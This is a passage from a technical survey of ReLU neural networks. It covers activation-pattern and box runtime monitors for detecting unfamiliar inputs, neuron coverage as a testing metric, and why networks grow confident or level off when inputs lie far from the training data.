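The MNIST network misclassified 1.19% of all validation images. At γ = 2, it misclassified the flagged images at about 27 times that rate.

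As γ grows, the monitor flags fewer images and a larger share of them are errors, but it also misses more errors. On 10,000 MNIST images, the network makes 119 errors. At γ = 0 the monitor flags 766 images, including 82 of the errors. At γ = 1 it flags 201, including 44 errors, and at γ = 2 it flags 60, including 19 errors. Cheng and colleagues present the monitor at γ = 2 as largely silent in normal operation, which is true, but it misses 100 of the 119 errors.

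The stop-sign results look better. All the percentages fit a set of 240 images, which would mean 79 warnings with 8 errors among them at γ = 0, and 11 warnings with 6 errors at γ = 3. Enlarging the zone would then have cut the false alarms from 71 to 5 while missing only two of the eight errors. But the 54.54% would be 6 images out of 11, which is too small a sample to rule out luck.

Cheng and colleagues increase γ until a warning on the validation images is likely to coincide with an error. The figures in the table also come from validation images, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

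### What a warning guarantees

Cheng and colleagues write that when the monitor reports an unseen pattern, the occurrence is "always genuine". They contrast this certainty with the probabilities that statistical detectors give, and argue that it would make the monitor easier to certify for use in cars.

The claim is correct in a narrow sense. A class's zone contains the pattern of every correctly classified training image of that class, so a warning means that none of those images has a pattern within distance γ of the new input's pattern. But the prediction can still be correct, and at γ = 2 the network correctly classified 41 of the 60 MNIST images that the monitor flagged.

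The certain part of the guarantee doesn't cover the chance of an error, which is what a driver or an engineer cares about. That chance can only be estimated statistically. Cheng and colleagues note that the 31.66% figure carries over to operation only if the images keep coming from the same source. Yet they also expect real driving data to deviate from any test set, and give this as a reason to distrust probabilistic claims.

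Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) prove in *Outside the Box* that a warning from a "converged" monitor shows that the input does not belong to the predicted class. A monitor has converged when no further input from a known class would enlarge its stored set. The result follows almost directly from this definition, since any input that did belong to the class would be inside the set. However, it is hard to know whether a monitor has converged. The MNIST monitor at γ = 0 had not, because 684 correctly classified new images had patterns outside their class's zone.

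To simulate convergence, Henzinger and colleagues also built their monitor from the test images of the known classes. This necessarily eliminated the false warnings on those images, so the result is not evidence that the monitor would avoid false warnings on new ones.

### Allowing for small changes in the input

False alarms were a practical problem. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, describes a network that steers by camera images on a laboratory race track. Small differences, such as a change in the light during the day, could trigger warnings when nothing was wrong. Cheng considers a false-alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for driving. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, give ten images per second as a realistic rate. At that speed, a 1% false-alarm rate would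 mean one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

Cheng solves this by storing a set of patterns for each training image. For every recorded unit, the method calculates lower and upper limits on the unit's total when each input value changes by up to Δ. It stores a 1 if both limits are positive, a 0 if neither is, and otherwise a dash, which accepts either state. This guarantees that an input never triggers a warning if each of its values is within Δ of the corresponding value in a training image.

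For the training example (0.3, 0.3) in the small network, with Δ = 0.25, the totals of units 1 and 2 stay between 0.05 and 0.55, so both units remain active. Unit 3's total is −0.4 and can vary by 0.5 either way, so the unit may switch on, and the stored pattern is (1,1,–). Cheng's method loosens only the units that might switch, whereas enlarging the zone with γ = 1 would also have accepted (0,1,0) and (1,0,0), which no change of this size can produce.

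On the race track, this cut the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten images per second, that is one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors had no false alarms but rarely warned about anything. The calculated limits can be wider than the true ones, and every dash makes the monitor more permissive.

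Cheng also extends the method to two bits per unit, dividing each unit's values into four intervals instead of two. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan note that Hamming distance then no longer has a simple meaning, because a change of one bit doesn't correspond to a unit switching on or off.

### From on-off patterns to boxes

Henzinger and colleagues store ranges of values instead of bits. For each class, they group the training images by their outputs at the monitored layer, then record the lowest and highest output of every unit within each group. Each group's ranges define a box, and the monitor warns if a new input's outputs at that layer lie outside all the boxes of its predicted class.

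A box monitor detects outputs of unusual magnitude but can miss unusual combinations of outputs. In the small network, with one box per class, the three training examples of class B give each unit a range of 0 to 1. The input (100, 100) is also labelled B and has the seen pattern (1,1,1), so an on-off monitor accepts it, but the box monitor warns because the units' outputs are 100, 100 and 199. The input (−1, −1) has the unseen pattern (0,0,0), so an on-off monitor warns at γ = 0, but the box monitor accepts it because all three outputs are zero, which is within the box.

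This box also contains the outputs for the input (0.3, 0.3), which belongs to class A. If the network misclassified a similar input as B, the monitor would not give a warning. Dividing a class into several groups makes the boxes tighter, so the monitor is less likely to miss such errors.

Boxes also take much less time and memory. A box needs two numbers per unit, whatever the size of the training set. On MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues built their boxes for four layers in about 8 seconds and checked 10,000 images in 2 seconds. The decision diagram for one layer of 40 units took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the images, and with 84 units it ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes. Shapes with diagonal sides fit the data more closely, but checking them took 121 seconds, and boxes on four layers had better detection and fewer false alarms than these shapes on one layer. *Customizable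 Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chooses boxes over more complicated shapes, partly because boxes need less computation.

A strict box monitor warns if a single unit is slightly out of range. One remedy is to enlarge the boxes. In an MNIST test with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging them by 9% removed all the false alarms, although Henzinger and colleagues found this figure using the test images. Another remedy, which Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan attribute to Hashemi and colleagues, is to warn only when more than a set number of units are out of range.

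Yahiaoui and colleagues' 2026 detector, described earlier, goes further and uses the number of violations as a score. In a fully connected network, they group the training examples by the Hamming distance between their activation patterns before drawing the boxes, so each box covers only a few neighbouring regions. The count doesn't measure how far out of range a value is. With the box for class B, (1.1, 1.1) and (100, 100) both have three violations, but the total excess is 0.4 for the first and 396 for the second. A variant uses this total as the score, but it did no better than the count on ImageNet.

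A user can turn any such score into a yes-or-no monitor by picking a threshold. The next table gives the share of ordinary images that cause a false alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of foreign images. As before, "far" images are obviously different from the training images and "near" ones look similar to them.

| Score | CIFAR-10, far / near | CIFAR-100, far / near | ImageNet, far / near |
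|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 32% / 48% | 59% / 55% | 51% / 66% |
| Distance to nearest training features | 24% / 34% | 54% / 61% | 34% / 71% |
| Yahiaoui and colleagues | 20% / 34% | 42% / 58% | 22% / 66% |

The box score has the fewest false alarms of the three on far images, but even its best rate is twenty times the rate that Cheng considers unacceptable. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more foreign images. On ImageNet, SCALE has a lower false alarm rate than any score in the table, at 17% for far images and 60% for near ones.

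Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested the box score on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, using the output of the last block. For near images, it reached AUROCs of 0.823 and 0.830, compared with 0.801 and 0.790 for the best other methods. For far images, it was slightly behind the best, with 0.920 and 0.930 against 0.928 and 0.932. The idea therefore doesn't depend on ReLU units, though this version has little in common with the original activation patterns.

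On-off patterns have remained competitive in another form. Olber and colleagues replaced the decision diagram with a direct search for the nearest stored pattern, which took about 8 milliseconds per image on VGG16. Their best version made the right yes-or-no decision 83.3% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. Guessing would be right half the time, but an error on one image in six is still a lot for a safety monitor.

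Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan conclude that the field lacks a rigorous way to design and validate such detectors. They admit that their own tutorial illustrates one of the problems, because it uses pictures of clothes as the only foreign images for a digit classifier.

### Neuron coverage as a measure of test suites

Software engineers have also used activations to judge whether a set of tests is thorough. For ordinary programs, code coverage is the share of lines or branches that the tests run. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage as an analogous measure for networks. It is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. If coverage is low, the tests may have missed part of the network's behaviour.

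Neuron coverage doesn't measure which combinations of units are active. With t = 0, the single input (1, 1) activates all three units of the small network, so coverage is 100% even though that input lies in only one of seven activation regions.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that coverage depends largely on the threshold above which a unit counts as covered. They scaled each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 and measured the coverage of 100 ordinary images on eight networks. On average, the images covered 86% of the units at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

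They mainly asked whether raising coverage improves a test suite. They altered the images with two standard adversarial attacks, adding a term that spreads activity more evenly over the units and so raises coverage. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images. They then measured the correlation between coverage and the share of altered images that the network got wrong, which they treated as the rate of detected defects.

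Across eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more), and 33 showed a negative one. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with how natural the images looked in only 1 of 64 results, and with how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes in only 3.

It is safer to conclude that coverage has no consistent relationship with defect detection than to infer, as Harel-Canada and colleagues do, that raising coverage is likely to harm it. Only one of the 33 negative correlations is strong, at −0.83, and many are close to zero. The added term also competes with the attack. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest setting, which may reflect this competition more than any effect of coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation,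 not causation. They warn against using coverage as the goal when generating tests, but they don't call the measure useless.

A later study tested the idea in another way and also found little support for it. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended an experiment by Yan and colleagues, using four data sets and nine models. They used a tool called DeepHunter, which rotates, blurs or otherwise alters images to find ones that raise coverage. They added misclassified images that raised coverage to the training set and retrained the network. The network's quality did not rise steadily with coverage. Retraining on misclassified images that left coverage unchanged worked about as well, with no significant difference on any of 11 quality measures (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487), though the study could have missed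 a small benefit from raising coverage.

Yang and colleagues also found that gradient-based adversarial attacks expose more errors than DeepHunter. But retraining on the results of those attacks did not repair the errors DeepHunter found, and tended to make them worse. This happened even when they limited DeepHunter to changing pixel values, brightness and contrast. A coverage-driven search may therefore find errors that other methods miss, even if higher coverage doesn't mean a better test suite.

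Other versions of neuron coverage are more like the monitors. One counts the units that go above or below their training range during testing, which is the same event that makes a box monitor warn. Another counts the different combinations of most active units, so it does register new ones.

Liu and colleagues reported more favourable results, but they used coverage to choose between networks, not to judge a set of tests, so their results do not contradict these findings.

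## What ReLU networks do far from all training data

As an input moves away from the training data, its activation pattern eventually stops changing, but the units' outputs can keep growing. A pattern monitor can't detect this growth, as in the example of the input (100, 100).

### Every ray ends in a single region

The inputs (t, −t/4) form a ray that starts at the origin and passes through the test input (2, −0.5) at t = 2. Unit 1 of the small network is active and unit 2 is inactive for every positive t. Unit 3's total is 3t/4 − 1, so the unit switches on at t = 4/3 and stays on. The output is t up to that point and t − 2(3t/4 − 1) = 2 − t/2 beyond it.

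| t | Input | Pattern | Training density | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.25) | (1,0,0) | 1.88 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, −0.5) | (1,0,1) | 1.36 | 1 |
| 10 | (10, −2.5) | (1,0,1) | 1.36 | −3 |
| 100 | (100, −25) | (1,0,1) | 1.36 | −48 |

The activation pattern and its training density do not change from t = 4/3 on. If the correct output is 1 all along the ray, the error is 0 at t = 2, 4 at t = 10 and 49 at t = 100.

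Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that every ray from the origin eventually stays in a single region, in any ReLU network. Each region is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves it can never return. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one. The same argument works for rays from any other point.

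The final linear function can also be constant. In the enlarged example, unit 4 turns on at t = 0.5 and turns off permanently at t = 3, so if the network's output is that unit's output, it is zero for the rest of the ray.

A region that contains the far end of a ray must be unbounded. *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser, 2022) gives a test for unboundedness that writes the region's conditions as Wx ≤ v, with one row of W for each unit. The region is bounded exactly when some combination of the rows, with a positive weight on each, adds up to zero and no direction is perpendicular to all the rows. For the region (1,1,0), the rows are (−1,0), (0,−1) and (1,1), which add up to zero, so this triangle is bounded. For (1,0,1), they are (−1,0), (0,1) and (−1,−1). No positive combination of these adds up to zero, because none has a positive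 first entry to cancel the −1s, so the region is unbounded, as are the other five. In large networks, a linear program searches for these positive weights.

If a network has fewer units than inputs, some direction is perpendicular to all the rows, so every region is unbounded. All the 96-unit MNIST networks described earlier meet this condition, since they have 784 inputs. But the output doesn't have to grow in an unbounded region, because moving an input perpendicular to all the first-layer weights leaves every activation unchanged, however far the input moves.

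In the small network, half of all directions from the origin end in a region with no training examples, so an input very far from the origin in a random direction is as likely to have an activation pattern seen in training as an unseen one.

### Confidence far from the data

When a classifier's outputs grow linearly, its confidence grows too. Suppose the small network uses its output f as the score for class A and a constant 0.5 as the score for class B. Softmax then gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(0.5 − f)). At three points on the ray, all far from any training example, the network predicts A with 62% confidence (t = 2), B with 97% confidence (t = 10), and B with a probability within 10⁻²¹ of 1 (t = 100).

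Hein and colleagues prove in their main theorem that this is the normal case. On the last region of a ray, the score of class k at the input αx is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of the region's matrix of slopes. If one class has the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩, its lead over every other class grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or leaky ReLU and with max or average pooling.

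The result requires that no region's matrix have two identical rows, and it holds only for almost every direction. The small network shows why both conditions are needed. In the region (0,0,0), both scores are constant, so the two rows are identical and the confidence in B is 62% at any distance. A quarter of all directions end there. Along the ray (t, −t/2), the output is constant at 2 from t = 2 on because the slopes of the two scores happen to be equal, and the confidence in A stays at 82%. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would have identical rows unless its output were constant anyway. That seems reasonable for wide networks, where some unit is nearly always active.

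Rescaling the softmax with a temperature doesn't help, because dividing all the scores by the same number only delays the growth in confidence. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because the network's confidence is high on inputs far from the training data. By contrast, a radial basis function network adds up bumps centred on the training examples. These bumps fade with distance, so the network's scores become equal and its confidence falls to chance level.

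As a remedy, Hein and colleagues propose training on noise. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalises the network for being confident about them. A stronger version, ACET, first changes each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel value to make the network as confident as possible, then penalises that confidence. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where a pure guess would have a confidence of 10%.

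| Images | Ordinary training | With noise images | With ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

ACET does not reduce accuracy here, with a test error of 8.44% against 8.87% for ordinary training. It works very well on noise and also on house numbers, which it never trained on, but has no effect on similar photographs from other classes.

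ACET cannot remove the growth along rays, because the network is still a ReLU network. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by a factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 with ordinary training and 45.3 with ACET. For MNIST, ACET raised it from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, which solves the problem in practice, but for CIFAR-100 it was 9.9 with both methods.

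This can matter even for inputs that are not extremely far from the training data. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to predictions over time and reports that the limiting behaviour already appears a few years beyond the observed time points.

### How soon the function becomes linear

A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so its output eventually becomes linear along any ray, but this may happen only far from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a rate of convergence for networks with one hidden layer trained on squared-error loss. The proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, which makes training equivalent to regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. Under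 these assumptions, the slope along a ray comes within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε.

A rough calculation may explain this rate. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b switches at distance −b/(w·v) along a direction v of length 1. It can switch beyond distance t only if |w·v| < |b|/t, which for random weights has a probability roughly proportional to 1/t. With standard normal weights and biases, about 3.2% of units switch beyond t = 10 and 0.32% beyond t = 100.

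Xu and colleagues tested ordinary networks by training them on simple functions of 1, 2 or 8 inputs, using over 2,000 combinations of data and settings. The networks had two or four layers, each 64 to 512 units wide. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions, took about 100 predictions along each one from the edge of the training range outwards, and fitted a straight line to them. According to their appendix, the line explained more than 99% of the variation in over 96% of cases, though the main text says it always did. A straight line would explain about 95% of the variation in a pure quadratic over the same distances, so the 99% threshold is less demanding than it sounds. Still, the predictions were clearly straighter than the quadratic functions that some networks had learned inside the training range.

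Linear continuation suits only some tasks. The networks failed outside the training range on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. They did well on linear functions and, with suitable settings, on the sum of absolute values |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which is linear along every ray from the origin though not linear overall. The error on a curved target grows quickly. Suppose a network fits x² up to x = 1 and then follows the tangent, 2x − 1. Its error is (x − 1)², which is 1 at x = 2 and 81 at x = 10.

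Even when the target is linear, a network needs the right training data. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the idealised setting, a network learns a linear function of d inputs exactly from 2d well-chosen examples, such as (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) in the plane. With random examples, the training distribution has to cover every direction from the origin. When they kept some inputs positive in training, or fixed one at a constant, the errors outside the training range were much larger. This fits the earlier point about untrained units, since some units are active only for the missing directions. The small network's training set has no example with two negative coordinates, so it doesn't cover every direction.

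A designer can also make the task linear for the network. The shortest distance to a place on a map can be found by adding the distance to each neighbouring place to the length of the road from there, then taking the smallest sum. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, can have this minimum built in, so that its ReLU parts only have to learn the addition. Xu and colleagues found that such networks extrapolated much better to new graphs than networks that had to learn the minimum themselves. However, the designer must already know which nonlinear step the task needs.

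Later work mostly confirms the linear behaviour but adds exceptions. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds that an infinitely wide network can extrapolate quadratically to inputs close to the origin, which is possible because infinite width allows infinitely many linear pieces.

Using a smooth activation doesn't prevent this growth. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured growth on both sides of the training data in a network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A single GELU unit grows on only one side, since it is nearly linear for large positive pre-activations and nearly zero for large negative ones. The network likely grows on both because some of its units are active on each side.

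### Return to a constant prediction

Experiments on images and text seem to contradict this. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction that doesn't depend on the input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training set, and for squared error it is the average training label. If the small network's outputs on its four training examples equal their labels, that average is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.4, whereas the network outputs −48 at t = 100.

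Kang and colleagues used eight data sets. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet objects, furniture in other artistic styles, skin lesions from other countries, blurred faces and product reviews by new users. The networks were convolutional, except for a transformer used for the reviews. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell these inputs from the training data. Its score is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the predictions were to the constant, and this held for three loss functions.

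The selection of reviews favours the paper's conclusion. To make the shift in the reviews larger, the experiment included only the new reviews that were misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this alone would move the average prediction towards the constant. The image results don't have this problem.

The proposed explanation is that the weight matrices in later layers respond strongly to only a few directions, and training aligns the features of familiar inputs with those directions. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside them, so multiplying by the weights produces smaller numbers, and the biases make up more of the output. For instance, if a layer responds to only one direction, a feature vector at 60 degrees to it produces half the signal of an aligned vector of the same length.

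Kang and colleagues checked each step on rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the rotation or noise increased, the signal in the later layers shrank, and less of it lay in the directions the weights respond to. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best constant prediction. Networks trained to predict their own variance predicted a larger variance for stranger inputs, so the effect isn't just that all outputs get smaller.

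Adversarial changes to MNIST digits were an exception, as they made the features larger and moved predictions away from the constant. Another exception was a network that estimates age from faces. It returned to the constant on blurred faces, but on faces with speckled noise it predicted higher ages instead. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles.

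The return to a constant output can be useful if that output leads to a cautious action. Suppose a network predicts the reward for each possible decision on a CIFAR-10 image, with +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any fixed class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that predicts these averages for every input will abstain. In the experiments, networks trained to predict rewards abstained more often as the images became less like the training data, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

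Something similar can happen in transformers that read a whole table of labelled examples along with a new case. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that such a transformer makes the same prediction for all sufficiently remote cases, assuming that its attention weights no longer distinguish between the examples. Its accuracy on those cases is then the share that have the predicted label.

### Why both results hold

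The theorem about confidence applies when an input is multiplied by a growing number, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed what an image shows. For example, rotating a digit changes the direction of its input vector but leaves the length about the same.

Their own theory makes the difference clear. It uses ReLU networks with no biases except possibly one at the output. In such a network, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies everything before the output bias by exactly 10, so

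output = length of the input × response to its direction + bias.

The theory only allows inputs of length up to 1, which rules out growth through length. The network's response to an input's direction shrinks when the input is unfamiliar. Suppose the bias is 0.4 and the response falls from 1 for a familiar direction to 0.01 for an unfamiliar one. For an unfamiliar input of length 1, the output is 0.4 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.41, very close to the bias. At length 1,000, it is 0.4 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.4. Unless the response is exactly zero, its product with the length will outweigh the bias when the input is long enough.

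Hein and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was less confident about photographs from other datasets, house numbers and noise than about its own test images, and it reached 99.9% confidence on noise only after they scaled the noise up. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit.

This limit doesn't guarantee low confidence, however. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise to the allowed range, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images. At the median scaling factor of 8.1, such an image is mostly white with dark specks, because about 88% of its values are at their maximum. A valid image can therefore resemble nothing in the training set and still get a confident label. Kang and colleagues say they don't yet know exactly when the return to a constant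 can be relied on, and these images are a good reason not to assume it.

### What layer normalisation changes

For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a layer's totals and divides the results by the totals' standard deviation. If an input is ten times as long, its totals and their standard deviation are both about ten times as large, so the factor cancels. The table shows the results on the ray (t, −t/4) when we normalise the small network's three totals before applying ReLU and leave the weights unchanged.

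| t | Output without normalisation | Output with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.30 |
| 10 | −3 | 0.32 |
| 100 | −48 | 0.03 |

The normalised output tends to 0 here, but with other weights it would tend to a different constant. The network is no longer linear within its regions because the standard deviation depends on the input.

For fixed weights, the output can't grow without limit if no connection bypasses the normalisation. A normalised value among n units is never larger than √(n − 1), so the layers after the normalisation only receive numbers from a limited range. The limit on the output depends on the weights, and could be very large if the weights are large.

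Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, also consider infinitely wide networks. They prove that if a network has at least one layer normalisation anywhere, its prediction after training, averaged over random initial weights, stays below a fixed bound for every input. Without normalisation, this average grows without limit for some training sets. They also show that fitting the training set isn't enough to guarantee a bound, since some weights fit it perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

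The formula they give for the bound needs a correction. It grows with the square root of the largest training label, but doubling every label doubles the predictions, so the bound must double as well. Suppose the kernel is at most C for any input paired with itself, its matrix on the n training examples has smallest eigenvalue λ, and the largest label has size y. The standard argument then gives

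|average prediction| ≤ y · √(Cn/λ).

This is still finite, so their conclusion stands.

In tests on sine, linear and quadratic functions, ordinary networks continued the trend from the edge of the training range, while networks with layer normalisation levelled off. Levelling off is wrong for a linear target, and Ziomek and colleagues caution that stable extrapolation need not be correct.

Layer normalisation did help on real data. Networks trained on small proteins to predict a measure of structural difference were tested on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation reached an R² of 0.50 on the larger proteins and ordinary networks 0.31, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always predicting the mean. On small proteins they were almost equal (about 0.60 and 0.58). Normalisation also improved age estimates from faces for ethnic groups missing from the training set.

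Limiting the output can't be the whole reason for the improvement. XGBoost, which adds up decision trees, also gives constant predictions beyond the range of its training data, yet it scored only 0.27 on the larger proteins. How a model behaves just outside that range may matter more than whether its predictions eventually level off.

*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a related result for several kinds of normalisation, showing that each normalisation layer reduces how steeply the output can change, by a factor that depends on the variance of the layer's inputs. However, the kinds behave differently on remote test inputs. Batch normalisation normally uses averages stored during training, which makes it a linear step at test time. A ReLU network with batch normalisation is therefore still piecewise linear, and its confidence can still tend to 1 along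 a ray.

Networks can return to a constant without normalisation. Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation and no normalisation. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the number of input dimensions explains this. When there are very many, the kernel of an ordinary ReLU network is nearly constant until the input vectors become quite long, so growth may not show at the lengths that real images have.

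### Guarantees outside the training range

As with empty regions, we can't guarantee anything about inputs far from the training data without assumptions about the task. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* compares sin(x) with a polynomial approximation of degree nine. The two differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, so training data from that interval barely distinguishes them. At 3π, sin(x) is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

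The usual bounds assume only that the target and the network don't change too steeply. They add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, and *Into the danger zone* shows that this penalty quickly makes the bounds useless. If each of d inputs ranges from 0 to 1 in training and from 0 to 1 + δ in testing, the distance is about δ√d, which is 2.8 for 784 inputs and δ = 0.1.

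The paper gets much further by assuming that the target is extremely smooth. Suppose each input ranges from −1 to 1 in training and from −ω to ω in testing, and let b₁, b₂, … measure how strongly the target varies with each input. If the b's also shrink fast enough, the worst error in the larger box falls roughly in proportion to 1/m with m training examples, provided that

(ζ³ − 1)(b₁ + b₂ + …) < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

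Here ε is a fixed allowance that describes the target's smoothness. The b's can sum to at most 0.36ε for ω = 1.1, but only 0.02ε for ω = 2. Doubling the range therefore requires the target to vary about 18 times less than extending it by a tenth does.

This result holds for polynomials and specially constructed tanh networks. It doesn't cover ordinary ReLU networks, and it applies to a box of fixed size rather than a whole ray. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) also bounds the errors of the two methods in its title where training and test data don't overlap. The neural networks in its experiments failed to extrapolate, which the paper connects to their linear behaviour outside the data.

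*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) proves that limiting how steeply a graph network's output can change with its input allows the network to learn some tasks from finitely many examples and perform them on arbitrarily large graphs. The task's correct output must also be limited in how steeply it changes.

The tanh networks above only approximate their targets but still have provably small errors some way outside the training range. Rocha and colleagues therefore go too far with their stricter view that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes the same structure that generated the data. Their view is more convincing for unlimited distances, where even a slightly wrong slope eventually produces a large error.

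One experiment by Rocha and colleagues also shows the limits of using distance as a warning. They used a wave-like function that depends only on the distance from a centre. A model that recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant test inputs with certainty from the training data alone. Groups of neural networks were confidently wrong on those inputs, while methods based on distance from the training data rated the same inputs as the most uncertain.
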